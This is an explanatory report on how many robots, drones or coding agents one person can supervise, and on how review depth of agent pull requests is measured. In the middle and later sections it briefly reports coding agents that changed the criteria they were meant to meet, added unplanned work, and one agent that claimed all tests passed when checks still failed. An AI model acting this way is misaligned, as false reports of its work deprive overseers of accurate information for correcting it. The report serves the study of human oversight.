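Researchers in this field often say that operators perform significantly worse once their utilization goes above 70 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite three works for this figure: Schmidt's analysis of air traffic controllers' workload (1978), Rouse's book on models of human-machine interaction (1983), and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on supervising autonomous vehicles (2007). In Schmidt's simulations of air traffic control, the average delay grew rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 percent.

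Some of this would happen in any queue, whether a person or a machine does the work. In the one-reviewer formula T = S / (1 − U), the average time to finish a task rises from 2.9 to 4 times S over the same range. The formula has no jump at 70 percent, so that figure is better read as a rule of thumb than as a point at which people fail. The experiment on autonomous vehicles adds some evidence that people's own performance also declines.

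Vehicles can be left waiting even when an operator's utilization is below 70 percent. If she sits idle because she hasn't noticed a problem, her utilization falls while the vehicle waits. Such delays were the largest source of waiting in the experiment with four aircraft, and the operator's idle time would have looked like spare capacity. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that situation awareness can decline when people have too little to do and grow bored.

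### Predicting the right number of robots

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether measurements from a team of one size could predict how many robots a person can handle. Their 12 participants sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects within eight minutes, and lost any robot still inside when time ran out. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a video feed.

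People collected more objects as they were given more robots, up to six. With six or eight robots, they collected only about three more objects than with two, although some came from deeper in the maze, and they lost more robots. Weighing the objects collected against the robots lost, the researchers put the best team size between four and six robots.

Interaction time hardly changed as the number of robots increased, but neglect time grew sharply. Operators with two robots had time to step in, and they corrected odd-looking routes before the robot needed help. With eight, they were more likely to leave a robot alone until it arrived, and they sent robots on longer trips. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, as well as on the robot itself.

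This makes the fan-out equation unreliable when someone applies it to a small trial. Crandall and Cummings compared four ways of predicting the best team size:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the number of robots in the trial; about 4 with eight robots |
| NT / IT + 1 | Also rose with team size; between 4 and 6 only when measured with six or eight robots |
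| NT / (IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly stable across trials, but too low |
| Robots' performance with and without attention | 3 from three of the trials, 5 from the one with six robots |

None of the estimates was consistently right. Adding wait time made them agree more closely, but the penalty for waiting seems to have been too large, at least in this task.

The researchers proposed measuring three things separately: how well interactions go, how well a robot performs while nobody attends to it, and how well the operator divides her attention. Measures of attention include *switching time*, the time she takes to decide which robot to help next, and how often she picks the right one. They estimated the latter by simulating the mission to find near-optimal choices and comparing people's choices with them. People chose the right robot less often as the team grew. An equation based on average times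 can't capture this decline, because it counts a minute spent on the wrong robot the same as a minute on the right one.

They then used measurements from each team size to simulate the other sizes thousands of times. The predictions followed the general trend but were slightly pessimistic, and those based on two robots were the least reliable for large teams. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a later paper by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, develops this approach to predict how a new interface or more capable vehicles would affect performance. The model still assumes that the vehicles work independently and that the operator deals with them one at a time.

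### Why published limits differ

By 2008, according to Cummings and Mitchell, simulation studies had reported that one person could control one to 12 unmanned aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The range was wider in practice. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, cites cases from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers mean by controlling a vehicle. Flying an aircraft by hand takes nearly all of a person's attention, while checking that it is still on course takes very little.

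In a series of studies with experienced military drone operators, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues found that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control at most three (*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, 2016). Supervising meant monitoring each aircraft's condition, while controlling meant running its mission and its cameras or other equipment.

The number of aircraft an operator could supervise depended heavily on the display. At first, five operators each used a paper checklist to compare 13 readings per aircraft, viewing one aircraft at a time. Checking an aircraft took about five minutes, and the operators said they couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft to their five. The researchers then changed the display to mark abnormal readings and show all the aircraft together. A check now took two minutes, operators spotted most faults within about five seconds,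 and they did just as well with ten aircraft. Finding the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, did not get faster because the new display only made it easier to see that something was wrong.

Research on automated road vehicles has also tried to study monitoring on its own. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting without intervening. Earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles, and the paper attributes much of the inconsistency to studies that mixed monitoring with interventions of different length and difficulty. Coventry University says that having each person watch five vehicles keeps operations efficient without overwhelming them. Someone who also had to intervene would presumably manage fewer.

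The largest number of robots one operator can supervise may not be the best number to assign. Whetten and colleagues compared people working alone with people working in pairs as they used robots to search for simulated bombs and mines. In pairs, each person kept more than a third fewer robots active. In the harder task, they reported less mental effort and answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander, but a pair found only slightly more mines than one person working alone. The researchers explain that the easy mines ran out, so the second operator mostly added spare attention. Whether that is worth another person's wages depends on how serious it is to miss something.

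### Swarms and driverless cars

Recent systems have many more vehicles per operator. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a program called OFFSET to develop swarms of small air and ground robots for use in cities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment late in the program that tested whether one operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles. By then, the team could consistently deploy large swarms by giving them mission-level objectives.

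The operator of a swarm gives instructions to a group instead of to each robot. If she takes a minute to send 60 robots to search a district, she spends one second per robot. The robots must then divide up the work themselves. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one method, tested at an earlier OFFSET trial, in which the user marks areas of interest on a tablet. The robots exchange information and adjust their paths so that, over time, they spend more of their search in those areas. The user doesn't have to supervise the swarm constantly, although the amount of mental effort this saves had not been tested when the paper came out.

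A swarm's size therefore can't be compared with the fan-outs from the maze experiments, where every robot needed its own commands. A person supervising 150 vehicles in three groups may have only three things to track, as long as no single vehicle needs help. But she can't know each vehicle's situation as well as an operator with four aircraft could.

Driverless taxis need individual help only occasionally. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it requests information from an agent and can use or reject the advice. The agents don't drive the cars. The 70 also include a US team that deals with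 collisions and the police.

If all 3,000 cars were on the road, 70 agents could give each one at most 84 seconds of help an hour, or about a minute if the agents were busy less than 70 percent of the time. The real allowance is higher because some cars are always off the road. Futurism notes that Waymo had not said how often its agents step in, so the ratio shows how the company staffs its service, not how many cars an agent can handle. An agent might be able to handle more cars or might already be stretched at busy times.

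Long neglect times make this staffing possible, because the cars drive themselves for most of the journey. The agents also share the work of a large fleet, so a burst of requests from one area needn't overwhelm one person. The cars send the requests, so agents don't have to watch 43 screens for signs of trouble, which removes much of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell found. But a car requests help only when its software detects a problem, so if the software makes a mistake without detecting it, the car sends no request.

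## What the vehicle research implies for coding agents

An engineer with several background agents is in much the same position as an operator with several aircraft. She starts an agent, leaves it alone, and returns when it finishes or gets stuck. If each run lasts 30 minutes (the neglect time) and then needs 10 minutes of her attention (the interaction time), the fan-out equation gives 30 / 10 + 1, or four agents. If each agent also waits 10 minutes before she gets to it, the corrected equation gives 30 / (10 + 10) + 1, or 2.5 agents.

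Even without waiting, four agents would take up all her time. If she kept to the 70 percent rule, she could manage 2.8.

The equation behind these figures assumes that the agents' tasks are alike and independent, that an agent performs worse when the engineer leaves it alone for too long, that each agent needs a roughly constant amount of attention, and that she can see which one needs her. For coding agents, each of these assumptions is at best partly true.

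### How many agents engineers run

Most engineers run fewer than four agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counts how many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each user had active at the same time over 30 days. Even at their busiest, 84 percent of users ran only one or two, 11.4 percent reached three, and 4.7 percent reached four or more. The count leaves out other companies' agents, so someone with two Claude Code sessions and three Codex tasks would be counted as running two.

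Heavy users run a few more sessions at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 interviews with 14 people in a Microsoft research organization, half of them PhD interns, who regularly ran more than two sessions at once. The participants estimated that they did 45 percent of their coding with several sessions, 49 percent with one, and the rest without AI. Eight usually ran three sessions. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

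The engineers interviewed mainly started extra sessions because they were tired of waiting for the first. An engineer who adds sessions until she no longer has to wait is finding her own fan-out by trial and error, so three sessions may be a fair estimate when they often stop to ask questions. One interviewee with five or six sessions said he was answering or redirecting them almost constantly. But this trial and error only shows when an engineer is fully occupied, and she may have stopped reading carefully well before that.

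### Overlapping and uneven tasks

Robots in a maze can block each other's way, and coding agents working in a shared file can interfere with each other's edits. If two agents edit the same lines, somebody has to decide which version to keep. Two changes can also merge without conflict and still break the program, for example if one agent renames a function and another adds code that uses the old name.

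Eleven of Long and colleagues' 14 interviewees divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. Two gave each agent a separate project, and one let agents overlap and resolved the conflicts later. Another found that reconciling the work of agents that overlapped in one repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Engineers therefore have to arrange for tasks to be independent, and a project may have only a few such tasks at any time. Olsen and Wood saw a similar limit when their robots crowded into one corner of the maze. Long and colleagues cite a case study in which a developer with four agents finished projects in half the time of a one-at-a-time workflow. The speed doubled rather than quadrupled, though the shortfall could have come from time spent on review as well as from tasks that had to be done in sequence.

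Tasks also vary widely in how much attention they need. An engineer can check a spelling correction in seconds, but a change to the tax calculation on invoices might take her all morning. An average of 10 minutes could come from nine checks of two minutes each and one of 82 minutes. During the long check, every other agent that finishes has to wait for her, which the average doesn't show.

### Idle agents and mistaken agents

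An aircraft that circles while its operator is busy burns fuel and may miss its target, whereas a coding agent that has finished or stopped to ask a question can wait with little harm. Its work does arrive later, though, and colleagues may merge conflicting changes before then. The engineer may also forget what the task was. After concentrating on one window, one of Long and colleagues' interviewees could no longer remember or even find the instructions from another.

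An agent that makes a wrong assumption can waste more work the longer it runs, because it keeps building on that assumption. Suppose the engineer asks for the invoice list sorted by date, then an export of the list and payment reminders in the same order. Five minutes into the run, the agent picks the issue date when she meant the due date. Up to 25 minutes of work may depend on that guess if the run lasts 30 minutes, and up to 115 minutes if it lasts two hours.

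*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints like this in 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from the summer of 2026. Developers described agents that changed the criteria they were supposed to meet or added work outside the plan. One wrote that over long sessions an agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions."

Before a merge, the engineer can discard a bad change in seconds, whereas a vehicle operator can't undo an aircraft crash. But she can't recover the time she spent reading the change before she found the mistake. Fan-out leaves out this loss because it measures how many agents she keeps running, regardless of how much of their work she accepts. By LinearB's merge rates, four agents at its best organizations would produce as much accepted work as 3.2 agents whose changes were always merged, and four at weaker organizations would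 produce as much as 1.5.

Engineers can limit the damage by checking earlier. One Reddit user automatically ran the most relevant test after every edit, so that an agent would detect a failure before building on the faulty code. This helps with broken code but not with the invoice list, where the tests pass with either date. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers steered and edited agents' work step by step because they considered a single unattended attempt unreliable.

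How long an agent can run unattended therefore depends partly on the engineer, as it did for the robot operators. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk would accept more autonomy. Two engineers with the same agent may have different neglect times, and the longer time doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment.

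### Seeing which agent needs help

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, vehicles waited mostly because operators hadn't noticed a problem. The engineers at Microsoft described the same difficulty. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and some watched for a small animation to stop, but they still found agents that had been waiting for an answer. The signals people missed most consistently were questions and errors, which needed the quickest response.

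Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside an engineer's existing agents, to make these signals easier to see. A planning screen shows which tasks would edit the same files and which depend on each other's results. A logger keeps a summary of each session. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs input.

In August 2026, 16 people at the company tested the tool. All but one described themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at running parallel agents. Each worked on two small apps for 20 minutes apiece, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub's Copilot. The researchers varied which app and which condition came first. Each app had six tickets, or written requests for changes. The ratings below are on a scale of 1 to 7:

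| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People completed 63 percent more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their peak. The differences are statistically significant in all but the last two rows. Nine of the 16 participants said neither condition made it easier to verify agents' output, while four preferred ParallelPilot for this and three preferred working without it. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but not whether it picked the right date.

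Some participants felt they knew less about what their agents were doing. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of it. With ParallelPilot they had less reason to check, and one person described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. If this happens over months instead of 20 minutes, the loss could become lasting.

Participants in the experiment didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything, and those tasks matter most for review load. The 63 percent increase therefore shows how much faster they could get changes out of agents, not how many they could responsibly accept. The researchers checked that the code implemented the tickets, but they didn't measure how well participants understood it.

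The tickets also limited the results. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six with ParallelPilot, so the study couldn't measure how much more the fastest could have done. In each app, two tickets changed the same file, and a third depended on the result of a fourth. At most four tickets could therefore run at once without one waiting for another or risking a conflict. The peak of 3.25 agents may reflect this limit as much as the participants' abilities.

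### Why longer runs add so little

When a robot gets stuck, the operator looks at where it is and gives it a new destination. She doesn't need to retrace its route, so a robot that travels twice as far before getting stuck may need no extra attention. But an engineer has more to review after two hours of an agent's work than after one, because all of it may be merged into the shared code.

The fan-out equation can include this difference. Suppose each run needs a fixed amount of attention, c, for tasks such as writing the request and later recalling what it was for. Reading and judging the result takes a further r minutes for every minute the agent ran. A run of T minutes then needs c + rT minutes of attention, and

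FO = T / (c + rT) + 1

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by T gives 1 / (c/T + r). As runs get longer, c/T shrinks toward zero and the fraction approaches 1/r. Fan-out therefore can't exceed 1/r + 1, however long the agent can work alone.

For illustration, let c be 2.5 minutes and r be 0.25, or 15 seconds of attention for each minute of the run. A 30-minute run then needs 10 minutes of attention, as in the earlier example:

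| Length of run (minutes) | Attention needed (minutes) | Fan-out | Fan-out if attention stayed at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.25 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 120 | 32.5 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 480 | 122.5 | 4.9 | 49 |

Doubling the run from 30 to 60 minutes would raise fan-out from four to seven if the attention each run needs stayed constant, but only to 4.4 if attention grows with the length of the run. In the second case, fan-out cannot exceed five. That limit includes the agent whose finished change the engineer is reading, so at most four agents are working at any moment.

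Reducing r has a much larger effect. Halving it would raise fan-out for a 30-minute run from 4 to 5.8 and the ceiling to 9. Eliminating c, the fixed time it takes to write or remember a request, would raise fan-out only to 5.

r can fall for good or bad reasons. An agent might spend an hour tracing a bug and then change three lines, which take little time to read. Clearer code or better test evidence could also let the engineer judge each line faster. Or she could read less of the change. The equation doesn't distinguish between these cases, and if she approves changes unread, r is zero and the ceiling disappears.

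The engineer already can't read everything an agent generates. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. An average adult reads prose at about 5.3 tokens per second. At that speed, reading everything would take six to nine minutes for each minute of output, and at an r of 0.25 she would get through only 3 or 4 percent. But much of the output is reasoning and logs that never enter the diff, and agents stop generating while tests run. So she may read most of a diff even if she reads very little of the total output, though code takes longer to read than prose.

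The simplest assumption is that attention grows in proportion to the length of the run, but it could grow faster if the parts of a large change affect each other and the reader has to keep them all in mind. Adding a term qT² to the attention needed would make fan-out peak at a run length of √(c/q) and then fall. With q at 0.001 and the other values unchanged, fan-out would peak at 3.9 for 50-minute runs and fall to 3.6 for two-hour runs. In that case, engineers would do better to divide long tasks into smaller ones.

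### Supervision before and after the run

Park and colleagues offer some evidence about where engineers' attention goes. They watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes each on a task of their own with their usual agents, explaining their thoughts aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the work. The researchers used these to adapt Thomas Sheridan's framework for overseeing machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which a person plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The new version has seven stages:

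| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Writes the goals and limits, which also serve as the agent's instructions |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Checks the finished work |
| Teach | Sends the agent corrections |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction personally |
| Update assets | Saves lessons in files or automated checks for later tasks |

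Sheridan counted checking the finished work as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage. They also separated waiting from monitoring. Some used the wait to plan another task or supervise another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. The researchers had shown the developers Sheridan's framework before the developers drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided the work.

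In a sample of 30 Reddit threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about review, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. These counts reflect what people discussed, not how many hours they spent, but they suggest that much of the difficulty comes after the agent has finished, when a dashboard of running agents is little help.

Many Reddit users tried to reduce that work by planning more carefully. They listed which files an agent could change and what it must leave alone, or wrote down before the run what would count as finished. Some had agents question them about missing details. A few claimed that a good plan let agents run for days or finish without corrections.

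Planning increases c in the equation and is meant to reduce r. On a 30-minute run, r must fall from 0.25 to about 0.08 to make up for five extra minutes of planning. On a two-hour run, it only has to fall to about 0.21, so careful planning makes more sense for long tasks. It is uncertain whether planning reduces r at all. Park and colleagues didn't measure its effect on later corrections and suggest this as a question for future studies. The people who posted about their success may also be those for whom planning worked best.

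### Fatigue from overseeing agents

The fan-out equation also assumes that an operator can pay attention equally well all day. None of the tests in the ParallelPilot study or in Cummings's two vehicle experiments lasted more than half an hour, so they can't show how people perform after six hours.

All 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed said that coordinating and monitoring parallel sessions took extra effort, and several found it tiring. Programmers used to get short breaks while their code compiled, but with parallel agents they spend those breaks answering questions.

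Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Fourteen percent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Financial Express' *What is AI ‘brain fry’?* reports that high levels of oversight were associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload.

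Personal accounts suggest that switching is part of the cause. In Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, a senior engineering manager describes switching between tools and checking their output until managing them took more effort than the original problem. In CBS News's *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, a consultant who builds automation systems says that one task might take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes. Gaps that short and irregular are hard to rest in, or to use for much except starting another task.

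The survey doesn't show that oversight causes the fatigue, because people who oversee the most AI may also have the most demanding jobs. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what had made them tired, because the question was specifically about fatigue from AI. Workers who used AI to spend less time on routine tasks reported less burnout, so AI use itself may not be the problem.

According to BGR's *New Study Shows What AI Is Really Doing To Your Brain*, workers in the survey reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools but lower productivity with a fourth. This result isn't directly comparable to the three sessions that were typical at Microsoft, because the survey counted AI tools of any kind in many occupations, and an engineer can run ten agents in a single tool.

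Engineers may also be handling more agents by working longer. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report by Multitudes, which tracks engineering work, on more than 500 developers. They merged 27.2 percent more pull requests but also made 19.6 percent more commits outside their usual hours. The report doesn't establish that AI caused either change. If AI caused both, part of the extra output came from longer days, and a company that counts only pull requests would mistake that part for a higher fan-out.

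### No measured limit

A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no measurements of fan-out or neglect time for coding agents. The available session counts show how many agents people choose to run. ParallelPilot's participants estimated that they could comfortably supervise 4 agents with the tool and 2.56 without it, but they made these estimates after an experiment that didn't require them to review code.

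To test this directly, researchers would give engineers different numbers of agents and ask them to review and merge realistic changes, some with planted defects. They would count the good changes each engineer accepted and the defects each one missed, ideally over several full working days. Any limit on the number of agents would depend on how the researchers weighed those two counts, as it did in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment. A missed defect does far more harm in a payment system than in a tool that five colleagues use, so the same engineer might reasonably run more agents when working on the tool.

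## Review depth and how it is measured

When agents finish changes faster than an engineer can read them, she can catch up by reading each one less closely. *Review depth* is how closely a reviewer examines a change, which is different from whether anyone looked at it. Code-hosting sites don't record review depth, so researchers have to infer it from indirect signs.

Review coverage counts every review equally, whether or not the reviewer examined the change. For example, one reviewer might approve a change that sorts the invoice list after seeing only that the tests pass, while another opens the file, notices that an invoice has two dates, and asks which one the billing team uses.

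Depth also differs from speed, because someone who knows the invoice code may check in three minutes what takes a newcomer 20 minutes. It differs from strictness too, which is how readily a reviewer turns changes down. A maintainer can reject a 2,000-line pull request without opening it, and a careful reviewer may approve a change because it is correct.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, distinguish the depth of a review from its effectiveness, meaning how well it catches problems. They sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In this theory, polished-looking code lowers depth because reviewers relax, while missing information about why the code exists lowers effectiveness even when reviewers try hard. A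 colleague could read every line of the sorting change and still approve the wrong date because he doesn't know which one the engineer wanted. Agarwal and colleagues offer the theory as a proposal for others to test, since it rests on what practitioners write about review, not on observed reviews.

### Reading time and a fixed budget

If an engineer reserves 120 minutes a day for review, she can give 30 minutes each to four changes but only five minutes each to 24. The table shows how fast she would have to read if every change had 61 lines, the recent median at the company that set out to double its pull requests:

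| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 122 |
| 8 | 15 | 244 |
| 12 | 10 | 366 |
| 24 | 5 | 732 |

Before coding agents, Google's engineers spent almost 40 minutes reviewing a median change of 24 lines, or about 37 lines per hour. This rate is rough because it combines medians, and the time presumably includes writing comments and rereading revised versions. At 40 minutes per change, the engineer's two hours would be enough to review three changes.

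A recent experiment suggests a much faster pace. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Anyone who read a whole file covered at least 460 lines per hour. At that pace, a 61-line change would take eight minutes, and a reviewer could cover 15 such changes in two hours. But the researchers had removed links to other files and supplied no tests, so a real change of that length would probably take longer.

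To review 24 changes, the engineer would have to read about 20 times as fast as Google's engineers, and 1.6 times as fast as a participant who used the full ten minutes. Neither pace marks the point where review becomes too shallow. Khojah and colleagues chose the ten-minute limit, and they didn't measure how many of the planted faults participants found.

The engineer could also set aside more time for review. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe both reading faster and moving hours from writing code to reviewing it. One argues that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint, a short planning period, is "skimming, not reading." If the sprint lasts two weeks, that is 20 pull requests per working day, or six minutes each with two hours of daily review.

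Reading time per line is most useful for comparing the same reviewer on similar code. If her average falls from 30 seconds per line to five, she has either learned the code or is examining it less closely. Even an accurate time can mislead, because an engineer who followed an agent's run and corrected it twice may need only two minutes with the finished diff, while a colleague may leave the same diff open for half an hour as he answers messages.

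### Reading code under an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. People had written all the code, but in two of each participant's four files, a label credited one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt it had supposedly received. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

An eye tracker recorded *fixations*, in which the eyes rest on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and *saccades*, the jumps between them. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest scanning or skipping.

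Participants looked at AI-labelled code for longer. The label added about five seconds on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60 percent. The length of the jumps hardly changed. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that participants had only spent more time on it.

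That conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice has examined it more closely, even if the jumps are the same length both times. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The label also came with highlighting, which could attract attention whatever the label says.

Reviewers may also look at different parts of a change when they believe a machine wrote it. In an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers with that belief shifted their gaze from the code to the tests.

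Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code. Checking the code against the prompt can reveal that an agent did something nobody asked for, but not that the request was ambiguous.

The interviews didn't always match the eye tracking, so survey answers about review habits may not reflect what reviewers actually do. In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey, most of the 239 practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but said they check both in much the same way.

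*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) outlines a planned, more direct experiment in which developers would review changes that agents actually wrote. Some would see only the diff. Others would also get the prompt, a short summary of the reasoning, or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers would measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. This would show whether extra reading time helps people catch mistakes, which the eye-tracking study couldn't show.

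### Comments on agents' pull requests

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly study GitHub review records. Much of this work uses AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that Li and colleagues first released in 2025. They compared the 7,122 agent pull requests in repositories with more than 500 stars to 6,628 human-written ones from the same group of projects. Of the agents' pull requests, 58.2 percent had no explicit review, compared with 75.3 percent of the human-written ones. Humans alone reviewed 21.8 percent of the agents' pull requests and 14.7 percent of the human-written ones, and bots took part in reviewing the other reviewed pull requests. The data end in June 2025, so they describe a very early period.

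*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined the points reviewers raised. The study covered 9,427 merged or rejected pull requests by agents, dating up to August 2025, from 1,391 repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers scored the 1,701 developers behind these pull requests by how many of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed. They classed roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

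Only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 22 percent, had review comments. The median number of comments was 3.6 for core developers and 2.0 for peripheral ones. After removing comments from bots, bare acknowledgements and remarks by people outside the sample, the researchers classified 340 by hand:

| Subject of comment | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in what the code does | 24.9% | 18.3% |
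| How easy the code is to maintain | 52.8% | 59.3% |
| Questions and design discussion | 14.7% | 13.5% |

The differences between the groups are not statistically significant. In both, most comments concerned maintainability, which includes naming, documentation and code organization. Before coding agents existed, reviewers at Microsoft also commented more on readability than on defects. A long discussion may therefore not address whether the program works, although suggesting a way to reorganize code can require as close a reading as finding a bug.

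Raw comment counts are even less informative when machines write many of the comments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that AI agents wrote 72 percent of them. Of the comments by people, 28 percent instructed an agent, for example to fix a formatting error, and 7 percent were commands or notices related to other automated systems. The researchers classed the remaining 65 percent as human review, but that category includes remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks."

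A deep review may also produce no comments, because the reviewer found nothing wrong or made the corrections herself. Developers in Cynthia and colleagues' sample added their own edits to about a quarter of the accepted pull requests. A developer who rewrites an agent's function has probably read it more closely than one who comments on its name.

### Requested changes, revision rounds and time to approval

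A reviewer who formally requests changes has found at least one thing to object to, but the number of requests reflects strictness and local habit as well as depth. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that repositories differed widely in how often reviewers requested changes to agents' work, even after he adjusted for the size and type of change and for which agent wrote it. One team may formally request changes for every small correction, while another writes an ordinary comment or settles the matter in conversation.

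Another common measure is the number of revision rounds, in which a reviewer responds and the author submits a new version. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at the company with the mandate. More rounds could mean that reviewers read more closely, that the code is worse, or that reviewers ask for more because an agent will try again within minutes and doesn't get annoyed.

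A reviewer can trigger a round of revision without reading any code. In one pull request that Cynthia and colleagues describe, a developer told GitHub's agent only that the automated checks were failing. The agent submitted a new version and reported that all tests now passed, but the checks failed again. Researchers who count commits would record this exchange as revision. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), for example, measures review activity by the number of commits, reviewers and discussion threads.

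Time to approval is easy to measure, but it consists mostly of waiting and starts at different points depending on the tool. Li and colleagues found that accepted Codex pull requests closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for human pull requests, and questioned how carefully anyone had reviewed them. But a Codex user can read the diff and ask for revisions before opening the pull request, so an approval within 18 minutes may follow an hour of close supervision. GitHub's agent opens its pull request when it starts work, so its median of 17.2 hours includes the time spent writing the code.

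Very short times are still hard to reconcile with review by a colleague. Russo found that 57.7 percent of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories merged within six minutes of creation. Merged agent pull requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. When he compared agents and people in the same repositories, 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of people's. In these cases, if anyone read the code carefully, they almost certainly did so before the pull request existed, and that person was most likely the engineer who started the agent.

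In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result in 6,337 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (93 percent). This suggests that the engineer running the agents usually makes the final decision, though a colleague may have reviewed some of the changes before the merge. Of these pull requests, peripheral developers merged 19.1 percent without running any automated checks, and core developers 11.2 percent.

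### Where the 61 percent figure comes from

Votazz's *AI Writes Half Your Code Now*, a software vendor's blog post, misreports a figure from Duma and colleagues when it says that about 61 percent of agents' pull requests get no human review. The figure appears in their paper but measures something different. The claim is widely repeated, and the post cites it as evidence that human review is "quietly disappearing."

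Duma and colleagues started with 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 20,621 (61.4 percent) had no recorded review by a person or an AI. Another 7,625 had been reviewed only by AI agents, so 84 percent showed no sign of a human reviewer, which is higher than the popular figure.

Someone may have read a pull request even if it shows no visible review. The researchers classified every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that somebody had silently approved, because they couldn't reliably distinguish silent approval from no review. They warn against treating their results as definitive evidence of less human oversight.

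People's pull requests often lack visible review too. The table compares agents' and people's pull requests within each study:

| Study and sample | What counted as unreviewed | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, over 500 stars | No explicit review by a person or bot | 58.2% | 75.3% |
| Duma and colleagues, same repositories | No review by a person or AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
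| Duma and colleagues, same repositories | No visible human review | 69.9% | 69.2% |
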